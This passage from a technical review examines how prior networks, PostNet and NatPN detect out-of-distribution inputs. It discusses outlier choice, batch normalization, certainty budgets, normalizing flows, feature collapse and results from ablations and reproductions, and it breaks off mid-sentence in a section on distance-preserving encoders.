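An experiment in the PostNet paper comes closest to isolating the effect of the outliers. Charpentier and colleagues trained two prior networks on MNIST with the reverse-KL loss, one with images of uniform noise as outliers and the other with FashionMNIST. They trained PostNet without outliers. Both prior networks classified about 99.2% of the test digits correctly, so they differed in what they had learned about outliers rather than in how well they classified digits.

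The table gives AUC-PR with ID inputs as positives and precision as the score. "Unscaled" marks the out-of-domain images, whose pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| OOD test data | Prior network, uniform noise | Prior network, FashionMNIST | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 72.2% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| KMNIST | 53.8% | 78.1% | 94.6% |
| FashionMNIST, unscaled | 9.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| KMNIST, unscaled | 8.9% | 9.1% | 100.0% |

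Using pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) instead of noise as the training outliers raised the network's score on Japanese characters (KMNIST) by 24 points, so the network learned something that applied beyond clothes. But its perfect score on held-out FashionMNIST images overstated how well it detected KMNIST images, and a test on clothes alone would have missed this weakness.

How bad the scores near 9% are depends on the sizes of the two test sets. Charpentier and colleagues held out a fifth of MNIST, or 14,000 digits. If they tested these against all 70,000 images of the foreign dataset, the lowest possible score is 8.8% and random ranking would give 16.7%. A score of 8.9% would be impossible with 60,000 foreign images or fewer. So the 53.8% on KMNIST is probably well above chance, while the scores near 9% mean the network rated almost every unscaled image as more familiar than almost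 every digit.

### Images on the wrong scale

The same reversal occurred on colour photographs, where it was complete. Charpentier and colleagues trained a small convolutional prior network on CIFAR-10, with noise as outliers, and tested it on unscaled images of house numbers. Its AUC-PR was 17.76%, whereas guessing would have given about 32%. A score of 17.76% is the lowest possible for these test sets, so every house number must have received a higher Dirichlet precision than every CIFAR-10 photograph.

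A detector that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, but only to someone who knows it is wrong and can reverse its output. On ordinary SVHN images the same network scored 56.6%, which is better than chance, so reversing its output would have made its result there worse.

This probably happens because the layers of such networks are piecewise linear, so a raw output grows roughly in proportion to the input far from the data. Multiplying all pixels by 255 then turns a slightly positive raw output into a huge one, and taking the exponential gives an extremely high precision. This would also explain the contrast in the MNIST table between unscaled clothes (87.5%) and unscaled characters (9.1%) for the network trained with FashionMNIST. Training had pushed that network's raw outputs for clothes down to about zero, where multiplication has little effect, but its raw outputs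 for many of the characters were probably still positive.

A system would receive unscaled images if someone forgot a preprocessing step, and a one-line check of the pixel range would catch the mistake. The test is more useful for showing how the network behaves far from both training sets, where the loss doesn't constrain the precision.

The same kind of failure occurs with tabular data, where a range check is harder because the columns have no natural limits. In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues trained a prior network on the motor currents of Sensorless Drive, with Gaussian noise as outliers. On measurements that had not been normalised, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities gave an AUC-PR of 100%, while the Dirichlet precision gave 23.59%. An ensemble distillation network got 23.58% on this test. Neither of these low scores varied between runs, so both are probably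 at the lowest possible value. The prior network spread its probability over the classes, as it should for an unfamiliar input, but with a very high precision. In a Dirichlet network, that combination means that the input is familiar but ambiguous.

### House numbers as outliers, faces as the test

The NatPN paper also has a CIFAR-10 prior network that trained with SVHN as the outliers. It classified 88.9% of the test photographs correctly, slightly more than PostNet or NatPN, so this was a competent classifier. The scores below are AUC-PR again, with precision as the score for the Dirichlet networks:

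| Method | SVHN | CelebA | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, SVHN as outliers | 99.9% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Dropout | 73.1% | 71.0% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble | 82.5% | 74.2% | 89.2% |
| PostNet | 79.2% | 75.8% | 92.3% |
| NatPN | 77.8% | 76.9% | 94.9% |

Dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute, switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions change. Neither dropout nor the other three methods had access to outliers. The prior network did worst of all on the CelebA faces, though its score varied widely between runs (±7.9 points). Its class probabilities separated faces from CIFAR-10 better than its precision did, but their score of 67.7% was still the lowest from class probabilities in the comparison.

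The prior network did worse than dropout on faces, which suggests that it learned something misleading from the outliers. If the outliers had merely failed to help, the two should have matched. A network can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs by detecting large, flat digits on a plain background. Faces lack those features, so a network that relies on them would classify faces as familiar.

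### Can rivals run a fair baseline?

Charpentier and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they chose the outliers and trained the prior networks themselves. Researchers often tune baselines less thoroughly than their own methods, so there is some reason to doubt the results.

The CIFAR-10 results in the PostNet paper are weak evidence of what a well-trained prior network would detect, because the prior networks tested there often misclassified familiar images. Using VGG16, a standard image architecture, Charpentier and colleagues reached an accuracy of 64.8% with their reverse-KL prior network and only 27.5% with their forward-KL network. Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% and 85.3% with a version of the same architecture. Part of the gap comes from the setup. Charpentier and colleagues trained on 60% of the images and kept the learning rate fixed, whereas Malinin and Gales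 used the full training set, varied the learning rate, and added flipped, shifted and rotated copies of the images. But a dropout network in the setup of Charpentier and colleagues still reached 82.8%, so something hurt the prior networks in particular.

Uniform noise was also a weak choice of training outliers. Charpentier and colleagues used it to avoid training on the test outliers, which would have been unfair, but they could have used CIFAR-100 instead, as Malinin and Gales had already done.

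Poor training can't explain all the results. The two MNIST networks classified digits about as accurately as PostNet did. On Sensorless Drive, the reverse-KL prior network classified 99.4% of the measurements correctly, but its AUC-PR for detecting two kinds of motor condition left out of training was only 38.1%, compared with 88.7% for PostNet. If the test included all the measurements from those two classes, guessing would have scored about 47%, which is better than the prior network. The columns of real motor data are correlated, unlike those of uniform noise, so a network that learned to tell the two apart by this correlation would accept a new motor condition as familiar.

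The failure on CIFAR-10 images is even harder to dismiss than the CelebA result. A fair objection to the CelebA result is that nobody would use house numbers as the only outliers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 result comes from the inventors of the method, who had every reason to choose good outliers for their CIFAR-100 network. They sensibly chose TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects, and the problem became visible only when the network was tested on CIFAR-10.

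### Batch normalization

Some of the disagreement between research groups has a more technical cause. Shen and colleagues noticed that other groups' results for prior networks, like their own, differed a lot from those of Malinin and Gales. Their reverse-KL prior network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 72.6% on SVHN with mutual information as the score, while Malinin and Gales had reported 98.2%.

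They traced the conflict to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside many image networks. They tested this by training prior networks on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, using two architectures (VGG-16 and ResNet), each with and without batch normalization. Detection improved when they removed it, even though the outliers stayed the same.

The way batch normalization works suggests a mechanism, though Shen and colleagues don't propose one. During training, the layer takes each internal feature, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation over that batch. It also keeps running averages of these statistics. In testing it uses the running averages, so a prediction doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The procedure assumes that all batches come from roughly the same source, and training with outliers breaks that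 assumption.

Suppose a feature has an average of 0 on ID images and 4 on outliers, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. If the training code passes the two kinds of image through the network in separate batches, the batch normalisation layer centres each batch on its own average. Both kinds then reach the next layer with an average of 0, which removes the most obvious difference between them. In testing, the layer instead subtracts its running average, which has settled at 2. ID images then reach the next layer with an average of −2 and outliers with an average of +2, and the later layers were rarely trained on values near either. This mismatch could damage classification as well as detection.

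Mixed batches avoid this problem. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, the average is 2 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so ID images are scaled to −0.9 and outliers to +0.9 in both training and testing. The scaling of ID images still depends on which outliers the developers chose and how many they put in each batch. Comparing separate with mixed batches, or keeping separate statistics for the two sources, would show whether the problem with separate batches causes the failure.

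The finding casts further doubt on the VGG16 results in the PostNet paper, because Charpentier and colleagues used a version with batch normalization. It doesn't obviously apply to their smaller convolutional network. They don't mention batch normalization when describing the prior networks of that design, and the accuracy of those networks on CIFAR-10 was also low (62.9% with the reverse-KL loss, against 71.7% for dropout). The finding also doesn't explain why one MNIST network detected clothes perfectly and another did not, when the main difference between them was the outliers used in training.

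### Does variety help?

The CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with the idea that training on varied outliers helps a network recognise new kinds. A network trained with CIFAR-100 as its outliers, which covers a hundred kinds of object, got better at detecting house numbers, while one trained with SVHN, which covers only the ten digits, was bad at detecting faces. But different groups ran these experiments with different metrics and test sets, so variety was not the only difference between them.

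Training on outliers from more classes does not guarantee that a network will recognise other kinds of outlier. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but the network trained with it still could not tell CIFAR-10 from its own training data. Outliers from many classes may still all be alike in other ways, such as their resolution or the camera and software that produced them.

Detection also depends on the loss. When Nandy and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL loss with their own in TinyImageNet classifiers and kept the same training outliers, the classifiers detected CIFAR-10 nearly perfectly. So a prior network's low detection score doesn't prove that its training outliers were too uniform.

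Outlier Exposure, which uses an ordinary classifier rather than a Dirichlet distribution, relies partly on the same comparison between ID data and outliers. The choice of outliers should therefore matter there too, and a better way of expressing uncertainty would not remove this dependence.

A direct test of whether more varied training outliers improve detection would keep the network, the loss and the number of outliers fixed. For example, one could train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 outliers drawn from ten, thirty or all hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and measure how well each resulting network detects house numbers, faces and TinyImageNet images. The outliers would all come from one dataset, so their content would become more varied while the traces of image processing stayed the same.

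## How do posterior networks manage without outliers?

Posterior networks don't need outliers to learn where evidence should be low, because they have a fixed total of evidence to distribute. A density model describes where the training data lie in the network's internal representation. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere. On two tabular datasets, detection of unfamiliar inputs was good with this density model and worse than guessing without it. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only inputs extremely far from the training data.

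### From input to evidence

PostNet starts with an encoder, an ordinary network without its final classification layer, which compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent position. The default length is six, even for a CIFAR-10 photograph of 3,072 numbers. A separate density model for each class then gives the density $P(z \mid c)$ of that class at $z$. PostNet multiplies this density by $N_c$, the number of training examples in the class, and adds the flat prior:

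$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, P(z \mid c).$$

Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 training examples each. A typical photograph of a cat might land where the cat density is 0.02 and the other densities are close to zero. Its evidence for "cat" is then 5,000 × 0.02 = 100, which gives a precision of 110 and a cat probability of 0.92. An unfamiliar image might land where every class has a density of 0.000001. Each class then receives evidence of 0.005, so the precision is 10.05, barely above the flat prior's 10, and every class has a probability of 0.1. An ambiguous image might land where the cat and dog densities are both 0.01. It would have as much total evidence as the clear cat, split evenly between the two classes.

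The density models are normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible map $g$ from the encoder's latent space to a second space, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, and in that second space the distribution is a standard normal with density $p_0$. The density at $z$ is

$$P(z) = p_0(g(z)) \left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if the map spreads a crowded interval of latent space over twice its length, the factor there is 2. PostNet uses radial flows, whose layers each push points towards or away from a learned centre. Charpentier and colleagues report that the flows add 80 parameters per class, while their largest encoder has 138 million. They also tried mixtures of normal distributions, which worked but were less stable to train.

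Charpentier and colleagues use a flow to model density in a low-dimensional space that the encoder learns for the classification task. They don't model the pixels directly because generative models fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels can fail to distinguish those photographs from images of house numbers.

### The certainty budget

Integrating the evidence for class $c$ over the whole latent space gives

$$\int N_c\, P(z \mid c)\, dz = N_c ,$$

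whatever shape the flow takes. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. It limits how much of the latent space can have high evidence. With $N_c$ = 5,000, evidence of 100 or more can cover at most 50 units of latent volume. If each of the six latent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, a cube reaching two standard deviations either side of the mean has a volume of 4,096. A single class can therefore have evidence of 100 in at most 1.2% of that cube.

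Prior networks have no such limit, which was one of Charpentier and colleagues' objections to them. The limit in posterior networks is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to latent positions, not inputs. If the encoder maps a photograph of a shoe to the same position as a photograph of a cat, which researchers call feature collapse, the network assigns both the same evidence.

The evidence is also hard to interpret as a literal count of training examples. A density is an amount per unit of volume, so its value depends on the scale of the latent space. Halving all six coordinates would multiply every density, and therefore the evidence, by 64, even though the data would be the same.

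### What the loss rewards

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. For an input with label $y$, the loss is the expected cross-entropy over all the probability lists in the predicted Dirichlet, minus a weighted entropy term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda\, H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)).$$

As before, $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, and $H$ is the differential entropy. The first part of the loss is the expected cross-entropy, which depends on the precision, unlike ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes and equal probabilities, ordinary cross-entropy is 2.30 whatever the precision. The expected cross-entropy is 2.83 for the flat Dirichlet and falls towards 2.30 as the precision grows, so the network can lower its loss by adding evidence. The entropy term favours a flat Dirichlet, but Charpentier and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to only 0.00001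 and report that the results hardly depend on $\lambda$.

If a network could produce any output at each input, it would minimise this loss by predicting $\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + \eta(x)/\lambda)$, where $\eta(x)$ again stands for the true class probabilities. This is also the ideal output of a prior network trained without outliers and with a target evidence of $1/\lambda$, or 100,000. The loss therefore pushes the evidence towards this same very high value at every training input. No term in the loss pushes the evidence down anywhere else, so only the budget keeps it from rising everywhere.

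The budget also affects what the encoder learns. A class with 5,000 training examples would have to fit into 0.05 units of latent volume to have evidence of 100,000 at every example. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for packing each class tightly, which leaves most of the latent space empty. This helps if unfamiliar inputs land in the empty part, but the loss doesn't train the encoder to put them there.

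Early in training, the encoder may place inputs where all the flows have almost no density. All the evidence is then near zero, the predictions are flat, and there is little signal to move the latent positions and the flows toward each other. Charpentier and colleagues therefore put a batch normalization layer after the encoder, which keeps the latent positions in a standard range where the flows initially have some density. They found this made training more stable. The layer shouldn't cause the problems it caused in prior networks, because every training batch comes from the same source.

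### One density for all classes

NatPN separates two jobs that PostNet's class densities do together. A linear layer with a softmax turns the latent position into ordinary class probabilities $\chi_c$, and a single flow sets the total evidence $n$:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + n\, \chi_c, \qquad n = N_H\, P(z).$$

An ambiguous but familiar image has a high density and probabilities split between classes. For an unfamiliar image, the softmax may be as overconfident as in any other classifier, but this hardly matters if $n$ is close to zero, because the prior then dominates. NatPN is also somewhat faster than PostNet, since it uses a single flow. Charpentier and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, against 89 for PostNet and 362 for an ensemble of five networks. PostNet's disadvantage would grow with the number of classes, because it needs a flow for each.

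The budget $N_H$ no longer equals the number of training examples. It grows exponentially with $H$, the number of latent dimensions, because typical densities shrink exponentially as $H$ increases. For a standard normal distribution, the average density at a point drawn from it is $(4\pi)^{-H/2}$. A budget of 50,000, one for each training example, would then give an average evidence of 25 in six dimensions but less than 0.0001 in sixteen. NatPN's budget, for example $e^H$, compensates for much of this decline. Adding training data doesn't change this budget, so the evidence is even less like a count of observations. Multiplying a trained network's budget by a constant would rescale every input's evidence equally, so it would not change which inputs look most unfamiliar.

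The same design works for outputs other than classes. Many common distributions, including the normal and the Poisson, belong to the exponential family, for which Bayesian updating reduces to a weighted average. If the prior has mean $\chi_{\text{prior}}$ and weight $n_{\text{prior}}$, the updated values are

$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\, \chi_{\text{prior}} + n\, \chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}, \qquad n_{\text{post}} = n_{\text{prior}} + n.$$

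For classification, the prior mean is $1/C$ for each class and the prior weight is $C$, which gives the formula for $\alpha_c$ above. For counts, Charpentier and colleagues set both to 1. Suppose NatPN predicts hourly bicycle rentals and the linear layer outputs 200. The final forecast is 198 if the evidence is 99, but about 3 if the evidence is 0.01. Equal class probabilities make the uncertainty obvious, but 3 rentals looks like a normal forecast, so anyone using NatPN for counts has to check the evidence as well as the prediction.

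The approach can work on complex regression tasks. NatPN learned to estimate depth in photographs of rooms, and its evidence then separated rooms from street scenes with an AUC-PR of 93.2%, compared with 84.9% for dropout. This result comes from a single training run.

NatPN also adds a warm-up stage before the joint training and a fine-tuning stage after it. In both, Charpentier and colleagues hold the rest of the network fixed and train only the flow, by maximising the likelihood of the training data's latent positions. They found that these stages helped with more complex flows and datasets. This is to be expected because the joint loss rewards high evidence on the training data but doesn't require the flow to match how the data are distributed, whereas maximum likelihood does.

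### What happens far from the data

Theorem 1 in the NatPN paper concerns an input $x$ multiplied by an ever larger factor $\delta$. For almost every $x$,

$$P(f(\delta x)) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \delta \to \infty,$$

where $f$ is the encoder. The evidence therefore tends to zero and the prediction returns to the prior. The theorem assumes that the encoder uses ReLU activations, which make it piecewise linear, and that the density has bounded derivatives. It also assumes that on each linear piece the matrix $V$, which maps inputs to latent positions, has linearly independent rows.

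A piecewise linear network has a finite number of pieces, so once $\delta$ is large enough, the input stays on one piece. The latent position is then $\delta V x + a$ for a fixed $a$, and it moves off to infinity in a straight line unless $Vx$ is zero. The density must approach zero along that line. If it kept returning to some level above zero, each such point would have a ball around it containing at least a certain amount of probability, because the density's slope is bounded. Infinitely many of these balls, chosen so that they don't overlap, would contain more than the total probability of 1. For radial flows and mixtures of normal distributions, Charpentier and colleagues prove directly that the density approaches zero at infinity.

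The same straight-line growth probably makes prior networks overconfident on unscaled inputs. In a posterior network, it moves the latent position away from the region of high density. The argument applies to each of PostNet's class densities.

The "almost every" in the theorem allows a large exception. If $V$ maps 3,072 pixel values to 16 latent coordinates, the input can move in a 3,056-dimensional space of directions without changing its latent position. Independent rows cannot rule out such directions when the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input, although the paper's appendix suggests they do. The theorem still holds because an input chosen at random will almost never lie exactly in one of these directions.

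More importantly, the theorem covers inputs far away, not unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size. A photograph of a house number has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a cat, so a network could assign it just as much evidence without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't specify how large $\delta$ must be before the evidence becomes small. On Sensorless Drive, NatPN detected measurements that had not been normalised with an AUC-PR of 100%, which is consistent with the theorem. For normalised measurements of two motor conditions left out of training, which the theorem doesn't cover, its AUC-PR was 79.5%.

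### Removing the density term

Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet's components by removing or replacing them one at a time. They left two motor conditions out of Sensorless Drive and the "sky" class out of Segment, and used these as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives accuracy on the familiar classes and AUC-PR for detecting the unfamiliar ones, with Dirichlet precision as the score. The last row shows a prior network with the reverse-KL loss for comparison.

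| Model | Sensorless Drive: accuracy | Sensorless Drive: AUC-PR | Segment: accuracy | Segment: AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PostNet | 98.0% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the loss | 96.6% | 82.6% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| Flows fitted after training | 98.4% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Flows fitted after training, no batch normalization | 15.1% | 56.7% | 18.9% | 58.4% |
| No flows | 55.4% | 31.2% | 93.1% | 35.5% |
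| Prior network, uniform noise as outliers | 99.4% | 38.1% | 96.4% | 51.0% |

Removing the flows harms detection by far the most. If the tests included all the examples of the left-out classes, guessing would score about 47% on Sensorless Drive and 55% on Segment, and the lowest possible scores would be about 29% and 34%. Without flows, the network scored close to these minimums on both datasets, so it usually gave unfamiliar inputs more evidence than familiar ones.

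On Sensorless Drive, the network without flows also classified only 55% of the familiar measurements correctly, so its poor detection might be a side effect of whatever went wrong in its training. The Segment result makes this less likely to be the full explanation. There the network without flows was 93% accurate, about as good as two of the versions with flows, but its detection was still very poor.

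Segment may be an easy test for a density model, though. Charpentier and colleagues scaled each measurement by its range in the training data, which contained no sky. Sky is usually brighter than brick or grass, so many of its measurements probably fell outside that range. If so, the test partly measures how the networks behave outside the training range, where a density model has an advantage.

The network without flows was also unusually handicapped, because its loss still set a target of 100,000 for the evidence on every training input. Without the budget, the network could reach that target by raising the evidence everywhere. The ablation therefore shows that PostNet's loss fails without the density term, but not that every loss would.

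The special loss matters less. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy lowered AUC-PR by 6 points on Sensorless Drive and 2 on Segment. Cross-entropy alone doesn't determine a Dirichlet network's precision, but in PostNet the flows link the precision to the class probabilities.

Fitting the flows to an already trained classifier, instead of training the two jointly as PostNet does, lowered AUC-PR by 17 points on Sensorless Drive but raised it slightly on Segment. Even the lower score was well above guessing, so a density model can detect unfamiliar inputs from features that the encoder learned without it. The separately trained version needed batch normalization. Without it, accuracy on Sensorless Drive was 15%, where guessing among the nine classes would give 11%. Charpentier and colleagues did not report a test of joint training without batch normalization.

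Both versions with flows fitted afterwards detected the left-out motor conditions better than the prior network did, but the prior network was trained with uniform noise as its outliers, which is a weak choice. With better outliers, the difference can be small. In an appendix to the PostNet paper, a CIFAR-10 prior network trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers reached 73.4% on house numbers, compared with 75.6% for PostNet.

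The NatPN paper repeated the Sensorless Drive test with new training runs and a different split of the data. Guessing would score about 40% on this split. PostNet reached 92.6% and NatPN 79.5%, while dropout and an ensemble of ordinary networks both got 32.6%. A prior network trained with Gaussian noise as outliers got 30.1%. Combining five NatPNs by adding up their evidence raised the score to 83.7%, still below a single PostNet. NatPN may have scored lower than PostNet because its single flow has to cover nine separate clusters, possibly leaving some density in the gaps between them, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

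### How the settings were chosen

Neither PostNet nor NatPN trains on outliers, but outliers could still influence the results if researchers used them to choose the latent dimension, the type of flow or the budget. Charpentier and colleagues say they chose radial flows for PostNet as a compromise between flexibility, stability and compactness. For NatPN they ran a grid search over all three settings. Neither paper states which score decided the final choice, or whether that score involved outliers.

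The evidence is inconclusive on whether Charpentier and colleagues used detection scores to choose the default number of flow layers in PostNet. The default radial flow has six layers, and the appendix compares it with flows of two and ten. On Sensorless Drive, two layers would have raised the detection score from 88.7% to 98.0%, so they evidently did not pick the default to maximise that score. On Segment, MNIST and CIFAR-10, six layers gave the best detection of the three. But six layers also gave the best accuracy on every dataset except MNIST, so choosing by accuracy alone would have led to much the same default.

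The NatPN results on CIFAR-10 give more cause for concern. The appendix lists 60 combinations of latent dimension, budget and flow. The one reported in the main results has the highest evidence-based AUC-PR on both foreign datasets in the test, house numbers (77.8%) and faces (76.9%). It does not have the best accuracy or the best Brier score, a measure of the error in the predicted probabilities. On house numbers, the most accurate combination has an AUC-PR of 59.1%, and the one with the best Brier score has 64.7%. For MNIST, the reported combination also has the best Brier score, so there is no similar reason for suspicion.

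Several combinations have almost the same accuracy. Sixteen of the 60 combinations classified at least 88% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and their AUC-PR on house numbers ranged from 41.0% to 72.5%, below the 73.1% that dropout achieved in the same paper. Posterior networks are intended for developers who have no outliers, and such a developer could not have identified the reported combination from its accuracy or Brier score.

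## When does the density term fail?

The density term fails when the encoder places unfamiliar inputs in the same part of the latent space as the training data. It can also fail when the encoder keeps the two apart, because the density can still be high where the unfamiliar inputs land. Detection varies widely with the encoder, the flow and the number of latent dimensions. Pretraining the encoder on a large and varied set of photographs looks like the most useful remedy researchers have tried, but it relies on extra data that posterior networks were meant to do without.

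### Feature collapse

Feature collapse maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same latent positions, so no density model can separate them, however well it fits. The training loss doesn't discourage feature collapse because it depends only on the training inputs. For example, an encoder that needs only ears and muzzles to tell cats from dogs can discard everything else about an image, including the features that would distinguish a shoe from both.

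Partial overlap limits detection too. Suppose half of the unfamiliar images have the same latent distribution as the training data and the other half land far away. A perfect density model would rank the distant half correctly and the overlapping half at random, giving an AUROC of 75%.

Shen and colleagues showed the collapse by training a PostNet with only two latent dimensions and plotting its uncertainty over the plane. Uncertainty was low where the training data lay and high elsewhere, but the OOD data landed in the same region as the ID data. This suggests that the encoder failed rather than the flow, since two dimensions are easy for a flow to model and this one put its density in the right place. Shen and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that density models struggle even in moderately many dimensions.

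An encoder can also represent very little in two dimensions, so the plot probably exaggerates the problem. The PostNet that the same group trained on CIFAR-10 with six latent dimensions detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4%, using mutual information as the score. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was lower, at 86.3%, as expected if everyday objects share more features with the training classes than digits do.

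Charpentier and colleagues avoided such cases in the NatPN experiments on CIFAR-10. They left out CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet because they doubted that these datasets were OOD, since both contain animals and vehicles, as CIFAR-10 does. This doubt is reasonable for some of the images, but a wolf belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a detector should prevent a classifier from confidently labeling it a dog.

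### Blindness to what the task ignores

Some loss of information is deliberate. Charpentier and colleagues concede that a NatPN trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of colour, since its latent space might not represent colour. They consider it reasonable for the task to define what counts as OOD.

Ignoring a property works if the property has no bearing on the right answer. A shape classifier that labels a blue triangle "triangle" is correct, and flagging the input as unfamiliar would be a nuisance. But a property that is irrelevant in the training data can matter later. Suppose a network that identifies drugs from tablets was trained only on white ones, which it could tell apart by shape alone. A blue tablet of a familiar shape may be a different drug, but the network could assign it high evidence and the wrong name.

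### High density is not the same as familiarity

Even if the encoder keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, the density can rank them wrongly, because it measures probability per unit of volume and therefore depends on the coordinates. Stretching the latent space unevenly can change the ranking of inputs, although stretching it evenly does not. For example, if a familiar input has a density of 0.4 and an unfamiliar one 0.1, expanding the volume around only the familiar input tenfold reduces its density to 0.04, so the unfamiliar input now looks more familiar. The stretching loses no information, and the density model may be perfect both before and after it. Charpentier and colleagues cite Le Lan and Dinh (2020) for the warning that density estimation is unsuitable in a carelessly transformed space.

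An ideal prior network avoids this weakness because it learns the ratio between the density of the training data and the density of the outliers. Stretching divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A posterior network estimates only the density of the training data, so the factor does not cancel.

High density can also be misleading without any stretching. A standard normal distribution is densest at its centre, but in many dimensions hardly any data lie near it. In 16 dimensions, only about one draw in 900 falls within two standard deviations of the centre, although the density there is at least 400 times that of a typical draw. An unfamiliar input that landed in this region would receive more evidence than almost all of the training data. The same can happen inside each cluster of a more complicated density.

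Images have thousands of dimensions, so the effect can be very large. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) give the standard example. They trained Glow, a flow fitted directly to pixels, on CIFAR-10, and it tended to assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Charpentier and colleagues fitted PostNet's flows to a handful of learned features to avoid such failures. Using fewer dimensions reduces the problem, but it also makes the encoder more likely to discard information.

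### How much depends on the design

The PostNet paper reports results for four encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The last two columns give AUC-PR with ID inputs as positives, for which guessing would score about 32%:

| Encoder | Accuracy | Detection by precision | Detection by maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.6% | 57.7% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
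| VGG16 | 84.9% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| ResNet | 87.9% | 72.3% | 79.9% |

Changing the encoder moved the precision-based score by 20 points, and the most accurate encoder was not the best detector. The type of encoder also predicts detection performance poorly. Elsewhere in the paper, Charpentier and colleagues list another convolutional PostNet that had a slightly lower accuracy of 76.5% and reached 72.8% on the same test. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes such sensitivity to architecture, training procedure and data as a general drawback of methods that rely on a single network.

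More surprisingly, maximum probability beat precision with every encoder, even though the density term was designed to provide the precision score. The NatPN results show the same pattern. Charpentier and colleagues trained 20 versions with 16 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10, varying the flow and the certainty budget. In all 20, the evidence was worse at detecting house numbers than the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, and its performance varied much more between versions. Its AUC-PR ranged from 56.3% to 77.8%, compared with 80.2% to 84.4% for the entropy. The density may still contribute to the entropy's better scores, because low evidence pulls the class probabilities towards equality.

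Detection suffers when the latent space has too few or too many dimensions. For PostNet, Charpentier and colleagues compared 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions on the two tabular datasets and found a drop at 32. They advise using no more dimensions than there are classes, which still leaves room for each class to have its own direction. NatPN did best on CIFAR-10 with 16 dimensions. With radial flows of 16 layers, going from 16 to 32 dimensions lowered the evidence-based score on house numbers by between 1 and 18 points across all five budgets. Four dimensions also gave lower scores than 16 for every budget. Accuracy changed by little more than a point between 16 and 32 dimensions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that detection had deteriorated.

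### A failed reproduction of NatPN

Shen and colleagues got far worse results for NatPN than its inventors did. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, where mutual information gave an AUROC of 17.8% and differential entropy gave 67.0%. The inventors' AUC-PR of 77.8% was well above guessing, so the difference in metrics can't explain the conflict. In the reproduction, mutual information scores were mostly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, which means the unfamiliar images were scored as more familiar. The same reversal occurred on the three other OOD datasets, with AUROC between 14.9% and 26.3%.

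The gap between the two scores offers a clue. NatPN adds its evidence to a prior of 1 per class, so its Dirichlets can't be spiked, and mutual information then mainly follows precision. Differential entropy also responds to ambiguity. Two invented outputs for a ten-class network show how the scores can disagree:

| Input | Evidence | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
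| CIFAR-10 photograph | 100, all for one class | 110 | 0.035 | −33.3 |
| House number | 200, spread evenly | 210 | 0.021 | −22.9 |

The house number looks more familiar than the photograph by mutual information but less familiar by differential entropy. The reported scores would therefore make sense if the network gave house numbers more evidence than photographs but spread it over more classes.

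Using too few flow layers could cause this. Shen and colleagues used a radial flow with 8 layers, whereas the main CIFAR-10 result in the original NatPN paper used one with 16. NatPN's single flow has to cover all ten classes, and a flow with too few layers might be unable to form ten separate clusters. If it put its highest density between them, an image resembling no class in particular could fall there and receive both high evidence and evenly spread class probabilities. PostNet has a separate flow for each class, so it would not have this problem, which fits its much better scores in the same experiments.

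The number of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the inventors' tests with 16 latent dimensions, 8-layer flows scored between 56.3% and 65.5% on house numbers, which is clearly worse than the 68.5% to 77.8% for 16-layer flows but still much better than guessing. The encoders and training schedules also differed. Rounding error is another possible cause, because the mutual information of a very sharp Dirichlet is a tiny difference between much larger numbers. Ranking the same images directly by precision would show whether the problem lies in the density or the score.

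One of the paper's tables lists a single flow for PostNet and several for NatPN, the reverse of the original designs. The mistake is probably harmless, because the appendix describes the experiments with the correct numbers.

### Encoders that preserve distances

The most direct remedy for feature collapse is to stop the encoder from moving distant inputs close together. Researchers do this with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the encoder may shrink or stretch distances. A common way to impose it uses residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c$ below 1, then the layer $h(x) = x + g(x)$ satisfies

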